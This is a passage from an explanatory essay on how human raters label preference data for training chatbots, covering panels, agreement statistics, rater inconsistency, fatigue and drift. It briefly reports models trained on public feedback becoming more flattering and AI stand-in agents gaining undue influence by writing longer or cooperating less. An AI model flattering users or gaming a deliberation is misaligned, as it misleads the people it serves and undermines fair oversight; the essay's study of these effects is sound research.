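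However, much of the pooled model's advantage came from its longer answers. Training on PRISM also made models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both. The study had no model trained on a narrower pool, so it can't show how much the breadth of the pool helped. It does suggest that people with a good claim to decide still reward flattery.

### Slow panels

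If 300 people each spend three minutes on a pair at $28 an hour, one comparison costs $420. A thousand comparisons would cost $420,000, and the policy's answers would change again before the panel finished. A cheaper method is to give each pair to one randomly chosen panel member, for $1.40, and let the reward model average over the panel. The developer then can't see how the panel divides on any particular pair, so it makes sense to save the full panel for a few pairs that represent a general choice, such as whether to recommend a course of treatment.

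The panel could also choose written principles, which an AI judge applies to each new answer. Anthropic tried this in its Collective Constitutional AI project, where members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. The survey also finds little sign that developers have adopted such methods. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that principles chosen by most participants govern the model even for users who disagree with them. Majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can win others, but a religious minority might lose every vote about the end of life.

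Principles will probably last longer than judgments of particular answers. When the PRISM participants returned, 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, even though the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and 47% made changes when given the chance. Beltoft and colleagues propose that the deliberating body revisit contested principles at scheduled reviews. During training, a developer could also reconvene the panel whenever the model begins answering a kind of question that the principles don't cover.

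AI stand-ins would be faster still. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents interview people and then argue on their behalf about how to divide an AI safety budget. Most of the 746 participants preferred to take part themselves. But the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between joining the discussion and having a single AI system interview people and decide for them.

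In the team's earlier tests with simulated people, an agent had more influence if its instructions told it to write longer messages or cooperate less. That is a serious flaw in a panel whose authority depends on every member counting equally. Stand-ins can also misjudge the people they represent. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played each participant, read the same conversations, and picked that person's favorite of four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) reports that prompting a reward model to favor a particular group's preferences isn't enough to correct its biases.

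### Splitting an answer between two pools

A panel may also know too little to see what is at stake. Its members might prefer an answer that promises the father a painless death or a quick transplant, without knowing whether either is realistic. The persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment would probably fool a representative panel as easily as other generalists. Specialists could correct the facts, but their training gives them no special claim to decide how a chatbot should talk about dying.

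*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* recommends separate labels for separate qualities, each from raters in the appropriate role. It assigns the accuracy of a medication dose to raters who supply evidence, and political controversies to raters with authority. For the dialysis question, this could work as follows:

1. Clinicians check each answer for false claims and dangerous omissions, and cite the evidence for every objection.
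2. The developer removes the answers that fail and trains an accuracy model on the clinicians' verdicts.
3. Panel members read a short briefing on the medically acceptable courses, then compare the remaining answers on how they present the choice.
4. The developer trains a second reward model on the panel's comparisons.

The two scores then have to guide one policy. If the developer adds them up, a warm tone can make up for a medical error. An answer that loses 1 point for a dangerous mistake and gains 1.5 for kindness would beat an accurate but less warm one. Requiring a minimum accuracy score before the panel's score counts would prevent that. But someone has to set the minimum, and how much imprecision to accept for a clearer or gentler answer is a value judgment. The paper leaves the weighting open and suggests asking whether developers, experts or representatives should decide that too.

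Clinicians could also bring their own values into the first step. A doctor who thinks patients should never stop dialysis might fail every answer that mentions the option. Under a useful test from Beltoft and colleagues, a disagreement deserves to stand only if it persists after informed discussion, belongs to a recognizable group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than a fact that evidence could settle. An objection without evidence would then go to the panel.

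Some answers can't be divided this way. Two replies to the daughter can contain only true statements and still lead her toward opposite decisions, because one begins with the time her father might gain and the other with the burden the treatment puts on him. Choosing what to put first takes both medical knowledge and a view about what matters. For such pairs, clinicians and panel members could discuss the answers before the panel votes. This would be too slow for most of a training run but possible for a few dozen pairs per round. None of these experiments trained a model on labels split between two pools, so they didn't test whether the extra work would produce better answers.

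## Whether disagreement is error or a real difference

When two raters prefer different answers, one may have made a mistake, they may want different things, or the answers may be almost equally good. More votes, more time or a specialist can correct a mistake. But if one rater likes short answers and another likes long ones, better raters will probably split the same way, and replacing raters only changes whose taste the reward model learns. The developer then has to decide who has a claim to choose.

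### How to read an agreement figure

*Raw agreement* is the share of judgments on which two raters give the same verdict, and it can be high by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and they agree on 82. If each accepts half the answers, they would agree on about 50 by chance. If each accepts 90, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so their agreement is no more than chance would produce.

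Chance-corrected measures remove the luck:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first two raters score 0.64 and the second two score 0. Perfect agreement scores 1, and raters who agree less often than they would by chance get a negative score. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups who all judge the same items, and Krippendorff's alpha when different people judge different items.

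For scores on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. Here is a small invented example:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Strict rater | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The usual single-rater ICC for these scores is only 0.14, and Krippendorff's alpha is −0.40. But the two raters would agree on every preference comparison, because both rate answers 1 and 3 equally and above answers 2 and 4. Poor agreement on scores can therefore come entirely from a difference in strictness, which doesn't affect preference comparisons.

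High agreement can also be misleading. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a television violence study whose detailed rules produced consistent labels but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama.

### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted disagreements by cause in two datasets, MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, an older NVIDIA dataset in which three to five raters scored each answer. Not counting pairs where every rater saw at most a slight difference, raters took opposite sides on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

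The researchers developed their list of causes by reading 100 of these pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
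| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described such a server, and the other started acting like one. Expertise in databases can't settle which of those the user wanted.

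Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than rater mistakes. The table supports this, but not conclusively. They inferred the causes from the pairs, and when three of them independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.6. A false claim that fooled some raters could also have fooled the researchers. And a large difference in length doesn't show that each rater has a stable preference about length, since the same person might choose differently next week.

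Their experiments do show what happens when a developer treats all disagreement as error. Ordinary reward models favored one answer about as decisively on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every individual label. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer distinguished the two kinds of pair better. A developer could use such a model to find the comparisons that need a decision about whose view should count.

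### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Disagreement about an answer's length is seldom dangerous. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists agree when an answer could affect someone's safety. Three certified psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, scored chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. Psychiatrist A had 4 years of clinical experience and specialized in children and adolescents, B had 13 years and specialized in adults, and C had 8 years and specialized in both.

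The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences. Each then scored the same 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which of four models had written them. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

| Criterion | ICC, single rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
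| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Severity of possible harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |

Every criterion had an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. The psychiatrists also agreed less when an answer was more dangerous. On average, a score differed from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores by 0.60 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points.

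In the interviews, psychiatrist A reported first asking whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive them away. C focused on the user's culture and wanted the chatbot to say that it was an AI and not a professional. B also said that no objective test, like a blood test, exists for a good response. Jafari and colleagues argue that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, and that further discussion would only force someone to give theirs up.

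The interviews are better evidence for this than the agreement figures. On the boundaries criterion, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. A steady difference in strictness like this can produce a negative alpha, as in the small table above, though the researchers took the negative alpha as a sign that the psychiatrists scored in opposite directions. If the psychiatrists had compared pairs of answers on this criterion, C would have called most pairs ties.

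The rubric's wording may also have contributed to the disagreement. It described a 2 on boundaries as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. C seems to have applied the disclaimer part strictly, while A accepted an answer that didn't claim to be therapy and recommended professional help. One more sentence in the rubric could have specified how to score such answers, though A and C might still have disagreed about whether a chatbot should give the disclaimer.

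C's harm scores averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. The researchers take this to mean that C saw more danger than the others, but their rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, so C appears to have found the answers safe. If most of the answers really were safe, a low ICC on harm is less worrying, because there was little real difference between answers for the psychiatrists to agree on.

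Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, which is a fair claim to base on three psychiatrists. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so we can't tell how often they would have scored the same answer differently a second time.

### A larger group of doctors

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether answers to health questions met particular criteria. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

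A physician's general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Replacing the harshest or most lenient physicians would therefore have changed little. The three psychiatrists may have differed more in strictness because they rated on a five-point scale, which leaves more room for such differences than a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion.

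Missing information was the best clue to why physicians disagreed. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out something they needed, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was a question medicine hasn't settled and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. If a message omits the patient's age, two doctors may imagine different patients, and a clearer prompt would help more than a third doctor's judgment. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

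The large share that depended on the case mixes firm views about particular answers with passing lapses. Separating them would require the same physician to judge the same case twice, and nobody did. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. For atypia, a borderline condition, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

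### Raters who disagree with themselves

A few studies have asked people to judge the same chatbot answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the overall figure is uncertain by at least 10 points either way.

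Someone who picks their usual favorite of two outputs 80% of the time will match their own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical tastes who are each this consistent will also agree 68% of the time. So a 32% disagreement rate between two raters wouldn't show that they wanted different things.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't express a preference. They searched PRISM, the broad survey of chatbot users, for pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

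In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, model and answer were identical. The researchers attributed 25 of these to people having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to confusion about the task and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These shares depend partly on definitions, since the researchers classified a case as having no real opinion when the content, such as a greeting, gave no basis for one. PRISM's participants also scored several models' replies together, so the same greeting may have looked better or worse depending on the other replies.

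In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. When the researchers considered two prompts equivalent apart from wording, the same person's scores for them differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the least consistent raters, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters had scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. If inconsistent raters were only adding random error, removing them should not have shifted the average in one direction.

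The result shows that the choice of raters can determine what counts as harmful, but it doesn't show that the remaining raters were more accurate. A rater who scores every prompt near 100 will look consistent even if they give the prompts little thought. Filtering for consistency may therefore have favored strict raters, which would change whose views prevail while appearing to be quality control. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

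Demographic, political, psychological and behavioral measures explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent people were, so a developer can't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring.

### What reading behavior reveals

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read before they chose. They blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and 300 participants revealed it by moving a mouse over the words. Three people judged each comparison, ten comparisons per person, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25. Their choices matched the original crowdworkers' labels 59% of the time.

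Participants who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and switched between the two answers more often. They read about the same share of the text (57% against 58%). This looks more like hesitation over close pairs than carelessness or firm opposing tastes, since people with firm tastes should choose quickly.

Re-reading makes these results harder to interpret, because it was more common among participants who agreed, even though going back and forth is a kind of re-reading. Participants most often returned to the answer they later chose, perhaps to confirm it. All these differences were small, and none shows what caused the disagreement.

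The recordings also showed that participants skipped more words toward the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected. Several raters may therefore miss the same error in the last paragraph, and their agreement would hide it.

### Which answers produce more disagreement

Raters agree more on some subjects than on others. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, two experts comparing long research reports agreed on 71.4% of pairs overall, or 0.43 after correction for chance. The corrected figure was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. We would expect this if taste matters more where there are fewer facts to check. Within medicine, Borgohain and Mariathas found no reliable difference between any two specialties.

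The gap in quality between the outputs matters at least as much. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank reports from six AI systems on computer science questions. Pairs of experts agreed on 55.3% of comparisons between the two best systems, and on 73.1% of comparisons between one of those systems and the worst. The researchers counted it as disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other didn't, so a more lenient rule would raise both figures.

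The choice formula predicts that people make more mistakes on close pairs, but differences in taste also matter more on those pairs. One of Hwang's experts favored reports that stayed on topic and covered what was needed, while another cared more about whether citations supported every claim. Both will choose a report that is better in every way, but if two reports are close overall, each expert's choice will depend on those priorities. So as a policy improves, error and taste can both produce more disagreement, and using a specialist will reduce only the disagreement that comes from error.

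Researchers can't tell error from real difference by agreement alone, even when they know which output is better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs of known quality levels. They chose the better one 66.9% of the time and agreed with one another 55.3% of the time. If everyone chose independently, with the same 66.9% chance of picking the better output in every pair, they would agree 55.7% of the time. Random error could therefore explain the low agreement, but so could firm personal views that differ unpredictably from one rater to the next.

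In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, when one rater stated a stronger preference, another rater was more likely to agree. But *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that this doesn't separate the quality gap between responses from noise.

The evidence on stronger models is less direct. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of short stories by recent models and agreed little more than chance would produce (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). Depending on the student, the story by the reasoning model (one trained to work through problems before answering) was preferred in 37% to 80% of pairs. Readers in an earlier study, which included stories of more uneven quality, agreed more, but the two studies used different readers, tasks and measures. The researchers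 attribute the low agreement to narrow quality gaps and to readers who valued different things. This fits Meta's experience with Llama 2, whose raters reported weaker preferences as the chatbot improved.

AI judges' verdicts did not reflect this disagreement. A group of AI judges favored the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of the pairs, while the students gave it 55.2% of their votes. A developer who sends comparisons to people only when AI judges are uncertain would have sent very few of these pairs.

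Raters don't always disagree more about a stronger model's answers. The three psychiatrists disagreed about equally over answers from GPT-5 and from the much weaker Llama 3.2, with average deviations of 0.505 and 0.502. When rating boundaries, though, they disagreed more about GPT-5's answers than about any other model's.

These studies compare different models, subjects or groups of people at one time. None follows the same raters through successive versions of one policy, so we don't know how much of the extra disagreement late in training comes from error and how much from taste.

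### How to separate the explanations

The most useful test is to show the same raters the anchor items again, after a delay and with the answers in reverse order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes this design for rating how similar two answers are. Raters were highly consistent with themselves but differed more from one another, especially over how similar the answers were in meaning. As an attention check, they also rated pairs of identical answers, and they gave the top similarity score 31 times out of 32.

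Suppose raters match their own earlier choices 90% of the time but match one another only 65% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, the share of pairs on which two raters have opposite usual preferences is

(self-agreement − agreement with others) / (2 × self-agreement − 1)

which is 0.25/0.8, or about 31%. If raters also match themselves only 65% of the time, the estimate is zero, and close pairs or careless choices are enough to explain the disagreement.

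A consistent rater can still be wrong, since someone who believes a false claim on Monday will probably believe it on Thursday. Ghafouri and colleagues add that asking a question again doesn't identify raters who consistently interpret it differently, as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

Comparing professional groups helps to locate stable differences. If two doctors agree 80% of the time, as do two generalists, but a doctor and a generalist agree 60% of the time, the groups differ in some way, perhaps in knowledge or taste. If doctors disagree with each other as often as they do with generalists, hiring more doctors won't produce agreement. The three psychiatrists show how much people within one profession can differ.

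The developer has to ask raters for reasons to tell knowledge from taste. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 passages where an AI judge had disagreed with them about relevance, along with the judge's explanation if there was one. The experts could keep their verdict, switch, or call the difference subjective. They switched more often on questions near their field than on questions they had written about their own research, and they called the difference subjective more often on the latter. A rater who switches after seeing a good argument had probably missed something, although some people will defer to the judge. Reasons given afterwards can also be rationalizations, so Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start.

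Taken together, the tests point to different remedies:

| What the developer finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict others | Close pairs or careless choices | Check attention, then add votes or drop the pair |
| Raters are consistent, and their reasons conflict about a fact | Some of them are wrong | Check the fact, and use specialists for similar answers |
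| Raters are consistent but understood the request or criterion differently | A vague prompt or instruction | Rewrite it and ask again |
| Raters are consistent, agree on the facts and still differ | Different priorities | Decide whose view counts, or reward answers that serve both |

The first test is cheap. Repeating 200 comparisons at three minutes each takes ten hours, which costs $280 at $28 an hour. If raters match their earlier choices about 68% of the time, 200 repeats would measure that rate to within about 6 or 7 points, provided the developer spreads them over many raters.

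## Whether fatigue and shifting standards explain the change

Over a training run that lasts for months, both the raters and the answers change. Raters get tired or bored, learn the task, pick up new standards, and leave. The answers often grow longer, as they did for Llama 2, so each judgment takes more reading. If the labels get worse and a developer wrongly blames the answers, they may pay for specialists when the existing raters only needed a shorter day. Wrongly blaming the raters may lead the developer to replace people who were doing as well as anyone could.

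Preference datasets seldom help settle this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that they usually don't record how long a rater had been working, when they took breaks or how heavy their workload was. Most of the evidence about tired raters therefore comes from other tasks.

### Tired raters

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports one of the few figures for preference comparisons, a drop of 0.08 an hour in the quality of either-or choices. Only five people made those choices, and the paper never defines its measure of quality, so the figure is little use for planning.

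Better evidence comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), in which 917 people each labeled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) reports, from the same data, that raters were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet offensive than the first, and 2.8 points less likely to call it hateful. The researchers had put the tweets in random order, but everyone who judged a given tweet saw it at the same position, so some of the decline could come from milder tweets landing near the end by chance.

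Another comparison in Kern's data avoids that problem. One group judged all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language, while a second group judged them in the opposite order. The groups labeled 54.4% of tweets offensive when that question came second and 59.0% when it came first. When other groups answered both questions about each tweet before moving on, the order made almost no difference (58.8% and 58.5%), so the hate speech question itself probably didn't lower the rate. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible cause, though seeing the same tweets a second time may also have made people react less strongly.

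Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed raters for longer in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, in seven batches between March and May. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. More than half of the fall came between the fourth and fifth batches.

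The students, two of them especially, also gave longer runs of the same label. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labeling on autopilot. But runs also grow when a rater uses one label more often. An attentive rater who saw the tweets in random order and matched the dataset's overall mix of labels would average runs of about 1.6. One who called 60% of tweets neutral and 33% negative would average 1.9. Longer runs could therefore reflect a new standard for what counts as neutral.

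Neither faster labeling nor tweet length explains the drop in agreement well. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the biggest change in speed came while agreement was still high. Agreement was also nearly the same for the shortest tweets (0.77) and the longest (0.73). But the longest group started at 16 tokens, so we can infer very little from this about chatbot answers of a thousand tokens.

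Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on those they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share a frame of mind. Agreement of 0.98 might also mean that the students sat together and talked, even though the software hid their labels from each other. The later batches were spread over more days and coincided with tests and deadlines, so delay, tiredness and exam pressure increased together, and three students are too few to separate their effects.

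### Experts at the end of the day

*Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 20 radiologists and 20 trainees looked for fractures in 60 sets of bone images, before and after a day of ordinary work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852. Accuracy here is the chance that a reader finds a random fracture case more suspicious than a random normal one. This is similar enough to a preference comparison for a rough conversion. In the choice formula, the fall corresponds to a 14% drop in β. The same drop would take a preference rater who was right 73% of the time at the start of the day to about 70% by the end.

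Expertise seems to reduce the effect of fatigue. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that trainees' ability to find fractures fell more than qualified radiologists' did, but it also notes that older studies disagree about whether performance falls during the day. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that radiologists' errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift, which is longer than most raters work.

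Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes a 2019 study in which essay markers became slightly stricter about some qualities of writing and moderately more lenient about others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales that spanned more than 400 points. The company's business is scoring tests, so it has an interest in this result, but the study suggests that a well-run marking operation can hold its standards fairly steady.

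### Standards that move with the answers

Raters' judgments can change without fatigue. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. One of them labeled two batches on different days, and called 5.6% of the passages from recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. This looks more like a new standard than fatigue, because fatigue should have changed the rate gradually during each batch, and the rate was flat within both.

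The answers raters read can shift their standards. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a rater noticed that after reading several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. A preference rater who has spent a month reading good answers may similarly become harder to please.

When people search for something like a tumor or a weapon in luggage, making targets rarer can raise the share they miss from 10% to 30 or 40%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found that people's ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Instead, people wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rarer. This shift was larger when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Smaller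 studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be inflated.

Without feedback, people sometimes widen the category instead. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found that when clear symptoms became rarer, participants started to count milder ones as mental illness, although the effect was small. Specialists' standards can shift too. Caruso and colleagues report that experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells both became more reluctant to identify one when targets were rare and they received feedback.

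As a policy improves, its answers contain fewer false claims. Raters who get constant feedback may then miss more of those that remain, and raters who get none may begin to treat trivial slips as errors. Comparing two answers partly protects against this added strictness, because being stricter toward both mostly affects ties, strength ratings and scores rather than which answer wins. But the label can still be wrong if a rater misses the only false claim in a pair.

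More raters won't correct a shift they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an illustrative example in which 20% of labels come from periods when raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. That kind of answer gains 3 percentage points overall, however many labels the developer collects. They are concerned that people under strain may favor emotionally validating answers, which they present as a hypothesis to test.

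### Watching for drift

Stiennon and colleagues called a gradual change in raters' criteria "labeler drift." To watch for it, they included comparisons between their baseline model's summaries and the human-written reference summaries in most batches. Neither source was supposed to change, so a change in how often raters preferred one over the other would suggest that the raters had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant.

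This is reassuring, but the check can miss some kinds of drift. If raters preferred the two sources about equally often at first, they could start choosing at random without changing the rate. A stricter view of accuracy and a looser view of style could also cancel out. Repeating the same pairs, as anchor items, shows which individual verdicts changed. Developers should hide the anchors among ordinary comparisons.

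Testing organizations do something similar with "trend scoring", in which current raters mark a sample of old exam responses again, as Donoghue and Sgammato describe in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that the rate of exact agreement between old and new marks can be misleading, depending on the sample, and that reweighting the sample corrects the rate's expected value.

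The same problem could affect anchor items. Suppose raters' accuracy falls by 2 points on clear pairs and 10 points on near-ties. An anchor set with equal numbers of each would show a fall of 6 points. If 80% of the actual comparisons are clear, accuracy on them overall falls by only 3.6 points.

### Separating the raters from the answers

In an invented example, raters agree with reference labels on 73% of comparisons at the start of training, and some of these comparisons are kept as anchor items. Months later, the same raters agree with the reference labels on 65% of fresh comparisons and 71% of the anchors. The anchors haven't changed, so changes in the raters account for about 2 points of the 8-point fall, and changes in the answers account for the other 6.

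Practice can hide part of the problem. If the raters had improved by 3 points to 76% on the anchors while falling to 65% on fresh answers, the change in the answers would account for an 11-point drop, and the raters' improvement would have offset 3 of those points.

This subtraction assumes that the two effects add, so that the change in the raters lowers their accuracy as much on new answers as on old ones. Under the choice formula, this is nearly true here. If the reference labels are correct and every pair is equally hard, a fall from 73% to 71% on the anchors means that β fell by about 10%. Restoring β would raise accuracy on the fresh answers from 65% to 66.5%, so the change in the raters would account for 1.5 points instead of 2.

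The assumption fails if tired raters cope with short answers but skim long ones. Fatigue might then lower agreement by 2 points on the old anchors and 5 on the new answers, which would explain most of the 8-point fall. The developer can check by randomly assigning fresh comparisons to the start or end of a session. If agreement is 68% in the first half hour and 62% in the last, fatigue has a much larger effect than the 2-point drop on the anchors. Adding some anchors from each new round also helps, because the set then includes answers like the current ones.

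The experts who wrote the reference labels may also find the new answers harder, and their mistakes will lower agreement even when the raters are right. The 6 points measure how much harder the answers have become for everyone, including the experts.

A fall of 2 points is also hard to measure. If the raters judge 400 anchors in both rounds and their agreement with the reference label changes on a fifth of them, the estimated fall has a margin of error of more than 4 points. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,000 anchors, which cost $2,800 a round at three minutes per anchor and $28 an hour.

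### When raters leave

A pool's average accuracy can change even if no individual rater's does. Suppose five raters are right 78% of the time and five are right 68% of the time, for an average of 73%. If two of the better raters leave and are replaced by two who are right 68% of the time, the average falls to 71%. That is the same 2-point fall as before, but no rater has become tired or changed their standards. Developers therefore need to track individual raters as well as the average.

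When a developer replaces the whole pool, the old and new raters should judge the same anchors and the same fresh answers for at least one round. The table continues the invented example.

| Agreement with reference labels | Anchor items | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old pool, at the start | 73% | 73% |
| Old pool, now | 71% | 65% |
| New pool, now | 74% | 72% |

Without the overlap, the developer would only see agreement rise from 65% to 72% and might think that the policy's answers had become easier to judge. With the overlap, the developer can see that the new raters are 3 points better on the anchors and 7 points better on fresh answers. If the effects add, 3 of the 7 points come from a general advantage, such as being rested. The other 4 come from something that matters mainly on the new answers, perhaps knowledge of a subject the policy has recently started to cover. The reference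 labels need to come from people outside both pools, or the labels may favor whichever pool is more like the people who made them.

The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how testing programs use this kind of overlap to adjust the later scores by the difference between the two groups' average scores. A developer could do the same to compare win rates from before and after the switch. But an average adjustment doesn't show which preference labels to change, so it can't repair the reward model's training data.

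### Rest, rotation and pay

Limiting hours is the simplest remedy for fatigue. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that caps shifts at 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Senior staff corrected reports no more often at night than during the day. But the night staff also handled fewer reports, about 20 an hour compared with 26, so the result can't be credited to rest alone. For preference raters, shorter sessions require more people or more days, and the Setswana project suggests that spreading work over more days may cause other problems.

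A developer could also send each comparison to the least tired rater. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested this idea with simulated raters on five standard datasets, including images of handwritten digits and data on survivors of the *Titanic*. Choosing raters by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue led to fewer labeling errors than choosing them by past accuracy alone. But Mortágua assumed that fatigue worsened performance by 2% or 4%, and gave the selection program each rater's fatigue level. The result shows how much this information might help if those assumptions hold, but it isn't evidence that real raters tire in this way.

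The order of the work matters too. Beck and colleagues recommend presenting items in random order, and note that active learning often sets the order to suit the model instead. In online training, the newest answers necessarily come late in the project, but mixing old and new pairs within each session keeps tiredness from falling mainly on one version of the policy. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which a short block with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report the rare targets that followed. Starting each session with a few answers that contain known errors might do the same for raters.

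Shorter tasks would give raters less to read. A rater could check one section of a long answer, for example, but would then miss any contradiction with another section.

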